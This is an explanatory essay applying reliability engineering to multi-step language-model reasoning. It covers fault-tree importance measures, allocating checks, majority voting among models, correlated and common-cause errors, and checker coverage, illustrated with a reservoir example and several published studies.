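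Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate method when the sum is greater than 0.1. For hardware, the sum is often well below that. Their sample of Space Shuttle data includes a burst disk, a part designed to rupture under pressure, which has a 0.0000255 probability of failing to rupture. Reasoning errors are usually more common. A chain of ten steps, each right 90% of the time, is not long, and it has the same numbers as Ruijters and Stoelinga's example. With twenty such steps, the sum is 2, but the true probability of failure is 0.88.

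The approximation also deteriorates in the reservoir tree if the routes become less reliable and everything else stays the same:

| Error probability of each route | Exact | Minimal cut set upper bound | Sum of cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.243 | 0.273 | 0.305 |
| 0.6 | 0.660 | 0.747 | 1.115 |

A tree this small needs no approximation. For a large reasoning tree with unreliable steps, a decision diagram is probably better where feasible. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend decision diagrams for models with many high-probability events.

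### Four measures of importance

An overseer usually wants to know which component to worry about, and the probability of a wrong root answer doesn't show this on its own. Engineers have several *importance measures* for this. Q is the probability of the top event, here 0.0617. Q(i wrong) is what that probability would be if component i were certain to be wrong, and Q(i right) is what it would be if i were certain to be right, with all other components keeping their own probabilities. For route 1's own mistake, Q(i wrong) is 0.218 and Q(i right) is 0.044.

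- *Birnbaum importance* is Q(i wrong) − Q(i right).
- *Risk achievement worth* is Q(i wrong) / Q.
- *Risk reduction worth* is Q / Q(i right).
- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing i has fully failed, divided by Q.

Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, explains Birnbaum importance as the probability that component i is critical, meaning that the system works if i works and fails if i fails. The two "worth" measures come from nuclear safety, where Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, wanted to compare the containment building with a reactor's other safety functions. Some texts define these measures as the differences Q(i wrong) − Q and Q − Q(i right) instead of as ratios, and the two differences add up to the Birnbaum importance.

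For example, route 1 determines whether the number of days is right only if exactly one of the other two routes is wrong (probability 0.18) and the survey, demand figure and voting step are all right (probability 0.965). Multiplying these probabilities gives route 1 a Birnbaum importance of 0.174. Its Fussell-Vesely importance depends on the cut sets that contain X1, which are {X1, X2} and {X1, X3}. At least one of these has fully failed if route 1 is wrong and so is route 2 or route 3, which has probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. Dividing by the top event's probability, 0.0617, gives an importance of 0.31.

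| Component | Error probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, survey | 0.01 | 0.948 | 0.16 | 16.2 | 1.18 |
| D, demand figure | 0.02 | 0.957 | 0.32 | 16.2 | 1.45 |
| V, voting step | 0.005 | 0.943 | 0.08 | 16.2 | 1.08 |
| X1, route 1 | 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 1.39 |
| N, side remark | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Routes 2 and 3 have the same values as route 1. The side remark gets the lowest possible value on every measure.

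With all three routes included, the Fussell-Vesely values add up to about 1.5, because a run in which routes 1 and 2 defeat the vote counts towards both routes' values. The values therefore can't be read as shares of a whole. The three routes' own mistakes together defeat the vote in about 45% of failed runs, although their separate values add up to 92%.

### Why the rankings differ

The survey has a much higher Birnbaum importance than route 1, but route 1 has almost twice the survey's Fussell-Vesely importance. The rankings differ because Birnbaum importance does not depend on how likely the component itself is to be wrong. An error in the survey is always fatal but rare. Route 1 is wrong ten times as often, though its errors are usually outvoted.

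The most useful ranking of components depends on what the overseer wants to decide. *Reliability Importance Metrics* (2021), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists several reasons to rank components, including planning maintenance and spare parts and working out which component probably caused a failure.

Birnbaum importance is the one to use for finding where a new error would hurt. Suppose an overseer wants to save money by having a weaker model do one of the subtasks, and this adds 0.05 to that component's error probability. The root's error probability then rises by 0.05 times the component's Birnbaum importance. If the weaker model supplies the demand figure, the root goes from 0.062 to 0.110. If it works on route 1, the root only goes to 0.070. The weaker model should obviously do one of the routes. (An overseer who has no fault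 tree can instead estimate such effects by rerunning the reasoning with one component changed.)

Risk achievement worth is useful for planning how to respond once an error has occurred. The survey, demand figure and voting step all have the maximum value, 1 / 0.0617, or about 16.2, because an error in any of them makes failure certain. A known mistake on route 1 multiplies the risk by about 3.5. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend this measure for deciding which failures need a contingency plan.

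After a wrong answer, Fussell-Vesely importance helps identify the probable cause. The demand figure ranks first at 0.32, with each of the routes slightly lower. Lambert reports that this measure is also called diagnostic importance, and his thesis uses importance rankings to generate repair checklists. He also gives a case from the 1975 reactor study that shows how a routine step can contribute most of a system's unavailability. Maintenance crews closed two valves in a reactor's emergency cooling system, and forgetting to reopen either one would disable the entire system. These two omissions made up 53% of the system's calculated unavailability.

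Risk reduction worth is the natural choice for deciding what to check before an answer goes out, because it shows how much the risk would fall if a component could no longer be wrong. It ranks the demand figure first and the routes second.

Using the wrong importance measure can mislead analysts. Lambert compares two redundant components, one of which fails at a hundredth of the other's rate, and Birnbaum importance is higher for the more reliable one. The same thing happens with two independent attempts at a problem when one right attempt is enough. If the attempts are wrong with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5, their Birnbaum importances are 0.5 and 0.01. This ranking is useful for judging where a new error would matter more, since the weak attempt is often wrong and the result then depends on the strong one. But it is a poor guide to which attempt is more likely to contain a mistake. Lambert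 concludes that analysts should decide what they want to know before choosing a measure.

According to NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, nuclear engineers usually sort plant components into categories using Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and only occasionally use Birnbaum importance.

All four measures need error probabilities. Without them, an analyst can still calculate *structural importance*, the fraction of all combinations of the other components' states in which component i is critical. This equals Birnbaum importance with every error probability set to one half. (Ruijters and Stoelinga call this fraction Birnbaum importance.) The survey's structural importance is 0.125 and route 1's is 0.0625. This ranks them correctly but makes the survey look only twice as important as route 1, when its actual Birnbaum importance is more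 than five times as high. The ratio is smaller because error probabilities of one half make it much more common for one of the other routes to be wrong.

### Three different things called Fussell-Vesely importance

The definition above, which Lambert uses, as do Andrews and Lunt, requires that a cut set containing the component has failed. Ruijters and Stoelinga define Fussell-Vesely importance more loosely, as the probability that the component has failed, given that the system has failed. Their definition doesn't require the component to have contributed to the system's failure.

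Russell and colleagues use a third version of the measure. They describe it in terms of the cut sets containing the component, but their program calculates (Q − Q(i right)) / Q, the share of failures that would disappear if the component were never wrong. Lambert calls this criticality importance and treats it as a separate measure.

| Component | A cut set containing it has failed | It has failed | Share of failures that would disappear |
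|---|---|---|---|
| S, survey | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| D, demand figure | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| V, voting step | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| X1, route 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| N, side remark | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The looser definition makes no difference for single-point failures, because each one is a cut set by itself. But it raises route 1's value above the demand figure, because it includes runs where route 1's mistake was outvoted and something else caused the failure. It also gives the side remark 0.20, more than the survey or the voting step, so it can't identify inconsequential errors.

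An overseer can easily compute the looser measure by accident, for example by collecting a hundred failed runs, marking every wrong subanswer and counting how often each component is wrong. The date of the dam would be wrong in about twenty runs and the survey in about sixteen, so the overseer might start checking dates.

Looking at successful runs as well would correct this. The date of the dam is wrong in a fifth of both failed and successful runs, whereas route 1 is wrong in 35% of failed runs and only 8% of successful ones. Dividing the share of failed runs in which a component is wrong by the component's overall error probability gives exactly its risk achievement worth. This is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 for the date, meaning no effect, and 0.35 / 0.1 = 3.5 for route 1. So the counts from failed runs are useful if the overseer also knows how often each component is wrong in general, at least as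 long as errors are independent.

The smaller gap between the first and last columns comes from runs in which a route contributed to the failure but correcting it would not have saved the answer. If all three routes are wrong, for example, route 1 contributed because the cut set {X1, X2} has failed, but correcting it would still leave {X2, X3} failed. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) work through the same three pairs in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*. They recommend the last column, which they call fractional contribution, for setting priorities because it has an exact meaning. It is the fraction by which the risk falls if the component becomes perfect, and also the fraction by which the risk rises if the component's error probability doubles.

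They also explain that people confuse the two measures because they are identical under the rare-event approximation. The choice therefore hardly matters for highly reliable hardware, but it matters more when errors are common. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, state that risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − FV), where FV is the Fussell-Vesely importance. For route 1, this formula gives the correct 1.39 with the value in the last column, but 1.45 with the value in the first.

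### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Suppose an overseer can check three of the reservoir's seven components. Each check takes the same time and always finds and repairs an error if there is one. The choice of ranking makes a large difference to the result:

| Rule for choosing | Components checked | Chance of a wrong root answer |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 0.062 |
| Most error-prone first | N, X1, X2 | 0.035 |
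| Highest Birnbaum importance first | D, S, V | 0.028 |
| Largest risk reduction first | D, X1, then S or X2 | 0.015 |

The first rule wastes a check on the date of the dam. The Birnbaum rule directs checks to components that would do great damage if wrong but are seldom wrong, and it does not reduce the vote's 2.8%.

With the last rule, the overseer should recalculate after every check. At the start, checking route 2 would lower the risk by 0.017 and checking the survey would lower it by 0.009. Once the demand figure and route 1 are known to be right, the routes can make the vote wrong only if routes 2 and 3 are both wrong, which is as likely as an error in the survey. Checking route 2 or the survey third is therefore equally useful. The fourth check should go to the other one, which brings the risk down to 0.005, and the fifth to the voting step, which brings it to zero. These five components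 form one of the tree's minimal path sets.

Some checks take longer than others, so the overseer should divide each reduction in risk by how long the check takes. If checking the demand figure takes three times as long as checking route 1, the overseer should check route 1 first.

Engineers have used this kind of allocation for decades. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that some industries cut their spending on activities such as testing and maintenance by as much as 40% without raising the probability of the top event. They also report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of that probability. The importance values usually fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude, so ranking the events didn't require precise data.

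The ranking in the reservoir tree is more sensitive to the error probabilities. The demand figure ranks above route 1 when its error probability is 0.02, but would rank below it at 0.018. Nobody is likely to know a language model's error rate on a particular subquestion that precisely. A sensible overseer would treat the demand figure and the routes as tied, and choose which to check based on the effort required. The zero for the side remark is much more reliable because it follows from the structure of the tree, whatever the probabilities are.

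Which component matters most depends on the overall level of the error rates as well as their ratios. Lambert plots the importance of one component that is needed on its own alongside that of a redundant pair with a higher failure rate. The single component is more important until failures become common, when the pair overtakes it. The same happens with the reservoir. Doubling every error probability would raise route 1's Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.31 to 0.44 and lower the demand figure's from 0.32 to 0.24. Halving them instead would raise the demand figure's importance to 0.41 and lower route 1's to 0.20, level with the survey's. This is because halving the error rates halves the chance of a single-point failure but quarters the chance that two particular routes are both wrong. If language models improve on every subtask together, an overseer should therefore move checks away from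 the redundant routes and towards the survey, the demand figure and the voting step.

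## When redundancy hides an error, and when it does not

The advice to check the redundant routes less holds only if the vote hides their mistakes. The 2.8% failure rate calculated for the reservoir's vote depends on the routes failing independently, and it is useful only if the voting step itself rarely fails. With language models, both assumptions need evidence.

### Two answers can reveal an error but not hide it

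A second answer can't simply take over when the first is wrong, the way a spare pump can when the main pump fails. If one route gives the reservoir's contents as 40 million cubic metres and another gives 55 million, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

Engineers use pairs of programs where a system has a safe way to stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

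The equivalent for a reasoning system is to withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. Suppose an overseer runs only routes 1 and 2 and accepts an estimate only if both give it. Both are right in 81% of runs. Exactly one is wrong in 18%, and the overseer gets no estimate. Both are wrong in the remaining 1%, and a wrong estimate gets through only if they give the same wrong value. The pair therefore lets through fewer wrong estimates than a vote over three routes, but it often gives no answer.

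The overseer can carry on despite a single mistake if there is a third route to form a majority, or a check that recognises a right answer. This masks the mistake but doesn't repair it. Repair requires a later step to find the error and correct it, while a masked error can go unnoticed. Every disagreement is therefore worth logging, even when the vote settles it.

### Copies of the last step inherit earlier errors

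Suppose a developer has three models do the final division in the reservoir calculation to guard against a mistake in that step. All three divide the same storage estimate by the same demand figure. If the demand figure is wrong, they agree on the same wrong number of days, and their agreement may make that result look more trustworthy than a single model's answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) that copying the last agent in a pipeline cannot mask an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage.

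*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same out-of-date data feed, the count is one. Adding reviewers doesn't raise the count as long as three approvals are still enough. If every reviewer who reads bad data is misled by it, this count is the order of the smallest minimal cut set in the fault tree.

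Using different models does not protect against bad data if they all read the same source. Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, a single error in that source can mislead all three models and make the result wrong. If one model reads three separate sources instead, a wrong result takes two errors, unless the model has a fault that appears every time.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Routes can go wrong together even if they share no document. If the same language model works on all three, it may confuse acre-feet with cubic metres each time. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, where several components fail for the same reason. An analyst who can name the cause should draw it as a separate event, like the survey error. Often nobody can name it in advance, so engineers estimate what share of failures have a common cause.

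The usual model is Fleming's *beta factor*, which splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones that bring down the whole redundant group (*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, 2026). The beta factor itself is the fraction of failures that bring down the group. The model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

Suppose the beta factor for the three routes is 0.2, so a fifth of each route's errors are shared. Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the model to probabilities, and their method gives:

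- Shared mistake: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Each route's remaining mistakes: (0.1 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.0816, which keeps the route's total error probability at 0.1
- At least two routes have remaining mistakes: 3 × 0.0816² − 2 × 0.0816³ = 0.0189
- At least two routes wrong for either reason: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0189 = 0.0385

The vote's inputs now fail in 3.85% of runs instead of 2.8%. If all the errors were shared, they would fail in 10%, and three routes would be no better than one.

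Shared errors also limit what more routes can achieve:

| Number of routes | Majority wrong, no shared errors | Majority wrong, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0385 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0247 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0203 |

The last column can never fall below 0.02, however many routes there are.

Common causes matter more when the routes are reliable. If each route were wrong only once in a hundred runs, a beta factor of 0.2 would raise the failure probability about sevenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.0022. With the original routes, the same beta factor raises it by less than half.

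In the fault tree, the shared mistake is a new event on all three branches, and it forms a minimal cut set by itself. Its probability is 0.02, the same as that of a wrong demand figure, and the chance of a wrong number of days rises from 0.062 to 0.072. Comparing the routes would not reveal the mistake, because they all contain it, but a careful check of any one route would reveal it as long as the person or model checking does not share the misconception.

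### The voting step can cost more than it saves

Call the voting step's error probability v. Leaving aside the survey, which affects one route as much as three, the storage estimate is wrong with probability

v + (1 − v) × 0.028.

A single route is wrong with probability 0.1, so the vote is better only if v, the probability that the voting step fails, is below 0.072 / 0.972, or about 7.4%. If the routes share a fifth of their errors, the limit drops to 6.4%. If they share all their errors, any chance of failure in the voting step makes the vote worse than a single route.

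A few lines of code that compare three numbers should stay far below these limits, but a language model that has to find the majority conclusion in three long reports may not. Tunctürk and colleagues note that no amount of redundancy among the agents can bring the system's failure probability below that of the voting step. They suggest passing cases to a human reviewer when the agents disagree, though the reviewer is another component that can fail.

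### Three models read chemical-hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues tried this analysis on a real system that looks up a chemical substance and returns the codes for its official hazard statements. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the codes from the images. They made only the third agent redundant and gave it saved copies of the pages, so they did not test errors from the earlier agents.

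Three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each read the pages for nine substances ten times. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls. The system kept each code that a majority of the models reported, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole set of codes matched the official record.

The researchers wrote the failure logic as a Bayesian network, a diagram used to calculate the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. The network includes a beta factor and a failure of the voting step, whose probability they set at one in a thousand. Each model's failure probability is a range because it depends on assumptions made before seeing the data.

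None of the models failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. These are the results for the seven substances with several codes, along with the estimated failure probability for a mix of 20% single-code and 80% multiple-code substances:

| | Failures on multiple-code substances | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 |
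| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 0.036–0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 0.012–0.050 |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. Two models that make the same mistake can outvote a correct third. At the observed rates, independent failures of Gemini and Qwen would coincide in about 4% of runs, or three of the 70. No failures coincided, but this is weak evidence of independence because all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and Qwen's were on three.

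The vote failed once, because of a rule that the network did not include. When a call returned nothing, the two remaining models had to agree on each code. In one run on acetone, a server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen omitted a code, so the vote dropped the code even though GPT-5-mini had reported it. With this fallback, a single error was enough to make the gate fail, where it had previously taken two. Under the same rule in the reservoir example, the estimate would fail in 19% of runs when one route gave no value, almost twice as often as with a single route.

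Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if the voting step failed 5% of the time, the range would rise to 0.083–0.108, which largely removes the vote's advantage over Gemini alone. Shared errors made less difference, since going from no errors shared to all errors shared raised the top of the range only from 0.062 to 0.072. However, the formula doesn't let shared errors be more common than the errors of the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever failed. It therefore can't represent a misconception that only Gemini and Qwen share.

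The study covers only nine substances, chosen for convenience, and ten readings of one page are not ten independent tests. When each substance was counted only once, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped. The hazard codes are public, so the models may have memorized some of them. The beta factor and the voting step's failure probability were assumed, not measured.

The advice to compare a redundant system with the best single model, not the average one, seems right whatever the sample size. But it assumes that the developer knows which model is best. A developer who would otherwise have picked Qwen gains a lot from the vote.

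### Programs by different authors fail on the same inputs

The evidence on shared mistakes is older than language models. Hardware parts often wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't mean design faults in separately written programs cause independent failures. Supporters of *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs, hoped that the failures would be independent.

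Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

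Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Programs written at different universities also shared failures. Some students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not blame the specification.

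Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high.

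In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

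Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting worked well against mistakes peculiar to one program and much less well against mistakes that many programs shared.

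### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

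More recent studies have also found strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. They measured *error correlation*, which is 0 if two judges' errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same items. The correlation averaged 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open models and was 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of these three was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

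By a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The ten small judges count as about 3.5 and the three frontier judges as 1.4. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures the amount of independent information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

The beta factor gives a rough prediction for the reservoir. If the routes' errors were as correlated as the frontier judges' errors, the beta factor would be about 0.59, and the vote's inputs would fail in 6.4% of runs instead of 2.8%.

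This prediction assumes that shared mistakes affect all three routes, and other patterns could give very different results. At a beta factor of 0.2, each pair of routes is wrong together in 2.65% of runs. If the third route were always wrong in those runs too, wrong routes would defeat the vote in 2.65% of runs. If the third route were always right, each of the three pairs would defeat the vote in different runs, for a total of 8%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together.

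Several studies have compared votes directly with the best single model:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote over 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often could not pick it out.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models as judges, the best group of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.
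- Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

Unequal quality explains part of this, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated samples from the best one by about 2.7 points. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that error correlation in mixed groups was low enough for voting to work.

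Repeated samples from one model provide weaker redundancy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) attributes this to systematic mistakes that recur whatever the random seed, and reports that giving each sample a different problem-solving strategy did not fix them. Using different models seems to help more. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between failures in all six comparisons.

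Chen found that all 67 models in one test were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among even this large mixture could have been right more than about 95% of the time. When 79 science questions had no answer options, every model was wrong on the same ten, but the models almost never all failed on a question when they could choose from a list. Subanswers in a decomposition tree rarely come with options, so results from multiple-choice tests may make redundancy look safer than it is.

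Letting the models read each other's answers before they vote adds another common cause. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. A system avoids this if it collects all the answers before any model sees another's.

### Voting at every step

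Every step in a long chain of reasoning is a single point of failure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed these points of failure by voting on each step separately. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave GPT-4.1-mini the current position and the strategy, and the model returned one move and the new position. For each step, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

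If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

Without voting, a model that errs once in a thousand steps would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With a voting margin of three, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per step, or one in a thousand for the whole puzzle. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting multiplies the number of calls, and that number is harder to plan for when the tree is still growing.

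The system solved the puzzle without an error, but the conditions were favourable. A program could compare the moves exactly, so the voting step was very unlikely to fail, and the samples' errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of protection stochastic redundancy, since it relies on random variation between samples.

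Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers supplied the same correct strategy to every call. If that strategy had been wrong, voting on the moves would not have masked the error.

Voting works less well on other puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied it at every step to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most steps were easy, but a few were wrong more than half the time. For o4-mini, such steps appeared once there were 12 pieces on each side, a puzzle of only 168 moves.

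More votes make the right answer less likely to win at a step like this. If each sample is right 40% of the time, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and less than a 2% chance when it is ten. One such step is enough to spoil the whole solution, even if the average error rate is low.

Disagreement among the votes can show that a step is difficult, but a model that is wrong almost every time will produce a nearly unanimous vote. A second model may be more likely to expose the error, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps largely differed between models.

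## Errors that a later step can catch and repair

A later step can sometimes repair a mistake that a vote would only mask. The fault trees so far cannot represent such a repair because they are *static*, meaning that an error stays in the set of failures once it has occurred. The demand figure in the reservoir example is a single-point failure because no later step rechecks it.

### Coverage

Engineers measure repair with a probability called *coverage*. Nelson (1990), in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, defines it as the probability that a system keeps operating correctly, given that a particular fault has occurred:

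P(correct operation) = P(no fault) + coverage × P(fault)

This definition also counts faults that redundancy masks. Separating masking from repair is more useful in a reasoning tree, so coverage here means the probability c that a later step detects and repairs an error before it does harm.

The formula assumes that checking does no damage when there is nothing to repair. That is doubtful for language models, because a model that reviews a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Let f be the probability of this, and q the probability that the subanswer was wrong to begin with. After the check, the subanswer is wrong with probability

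q(1 − c) + (1 − q)f.

Suppose the town has only a rough demand figure, which is wrong with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02. A checker repairs 70% of wrong figures and spoils 2% of right ones. After the check, the figure is wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.015 + 0.019 = 0.034, and the checker introduces more than half of that error. The check still helps, since the probability of a wrong number of days falls from 0.090 to 0.075. It would stop helping if f, the fraction of right figures it spoils, rose above 0.05 × 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.037.

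The same checker would have quite different effects elsewhere in the tree:

| Component | Error probability before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Rough demand figure | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Original demand figure | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Voting step | 0.005 | 0.021 |

The break-even point is an error probability of f / (c + f), here 0.028. The check makes a component more reliable if its error probability is above that point and less reliable if it is below. Each independent repetition of the check moves the error probability closer to 0.028 but never past it. Nelson advises engineers to aim fault tolerance at the most likely faults, and here the routes benefit most from the check. Checking all three would lower the probability of a wrong number of days from 0.062 to 0.041, as long as the checker's mistakes on different routes are independent.

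An analyst can add the check to the static tree as two new basic events, the checker missing a wrong demand figure (M) and the checker spoiling a right one (F). The single-point failure {D} then becomes the pair {D, M}, but {F} becomes a new single-point failure, much as the voting step did. The resulting probability is slightly too high, 0.0347 instead of 0.034, because the tree also counts F when the demand figure was already wrong.

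Coverage has several parts, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. If all three must succeed in turn, a checker that succeeds at each 90% of the time repairs only 73% of errors. In that paper, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model did. Perhaps a model can correct an error by redoing the work, without having noticed the error.

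### A fourth unit that makes a system less reliable

Small gaps in coverage can cancel the benefit of redundancy. Wu's *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* analyses an aircraft control system in which groups of identical computer units operate the control surfaces, and each group needs only one working unit. With perfect coverage, a group of four would fail only after all four units had failed. But if the system mishandles the first failure, the whole group fails immediately.

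Wu shows that this second possibility dominates when the units are highly reliable. The chance of losing a group is roughly n × p × (1 − c), where n is the number of units, p is the chance that a given unit fails during the flight, and c is the coverage of the first failure. In Wu's test data, the coverage was 0.992 with four units and 0.99 with three. The chance of loss is therefore about 0.032p with four units (4 × 0.008) and 0.030p with three (3 × 0.01). The fourth unit improves the coverage slightly, but it also adds another unit that can fail. In Wu's full calculation, removing it also made the system slightly more reliable.

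Coverage of damage to the control surfaces mattered even more. The calculated probability of losing control rose from about one in ten billion at 100% coverage to about one in a million at 85%.

Wu's list of what can go wrong during recovery includes missing a failure, raising a false alarm, blaming the wrong part and responding too slowly. These problems would also apply to a reasoning system. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) models events that interfere with a recovery already under way. A single value of c does not distinguish between these problems, and Wu warns that coverage depends heavily on the situation and is difficult to estimate.

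### Dynamic fault trees

A static tree also ignores the order of events. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a system with a main component, a backup and a switch that turns the backup on. The system keeps running if the switch breaks after turning on the backup, but if the switch breaks before then, the system fails when the main component does, even though the backup still works.

*Dynamic fault trees* add gates for such cases:

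- A *priority-AND* gate fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right.
- A *spare* gate replaces a failed component with the next available spare, and fails when none is left.
- A *functional-dependency* gate makes a group of components fail when a trigger event occurs.

Cut sets do not record order, so analysts of dynamic trees list *cut sequences* instead. For a main component P, a backup B and a switch S, these are ⟨S, P⟩, ⟨P, B⟩ and ⟨B, P⟩. ⟨P, S⟩ is not listed because it is harmless. An ordinary AND gate gives the cut sets {S, P} and {P, B}, which are conservative because {S, P} is fatal in only one of its two orders. Preventing one failure in each set still prevents the top event.

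In the reservoir example, a checker might compare the demand figure with the town's water bills. If the billing database goes offline before the comparison, a wrong demand figure goes undetected, but an outage afterwards does no harm.

An ordinary AND gate is enough here if the analyst defines the basic event as "database offline at the time of the check". A priority-AND gate over "database offline" and "demand figure wrong" would be incorrect. A switch has to act at the moment the main component fails, but a check may come several steps after the mistake, and the database could go offline in between.

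Spare gates suit failures that are obvious at once, such as a model returning nothing, but not plausible wrong subanswers.

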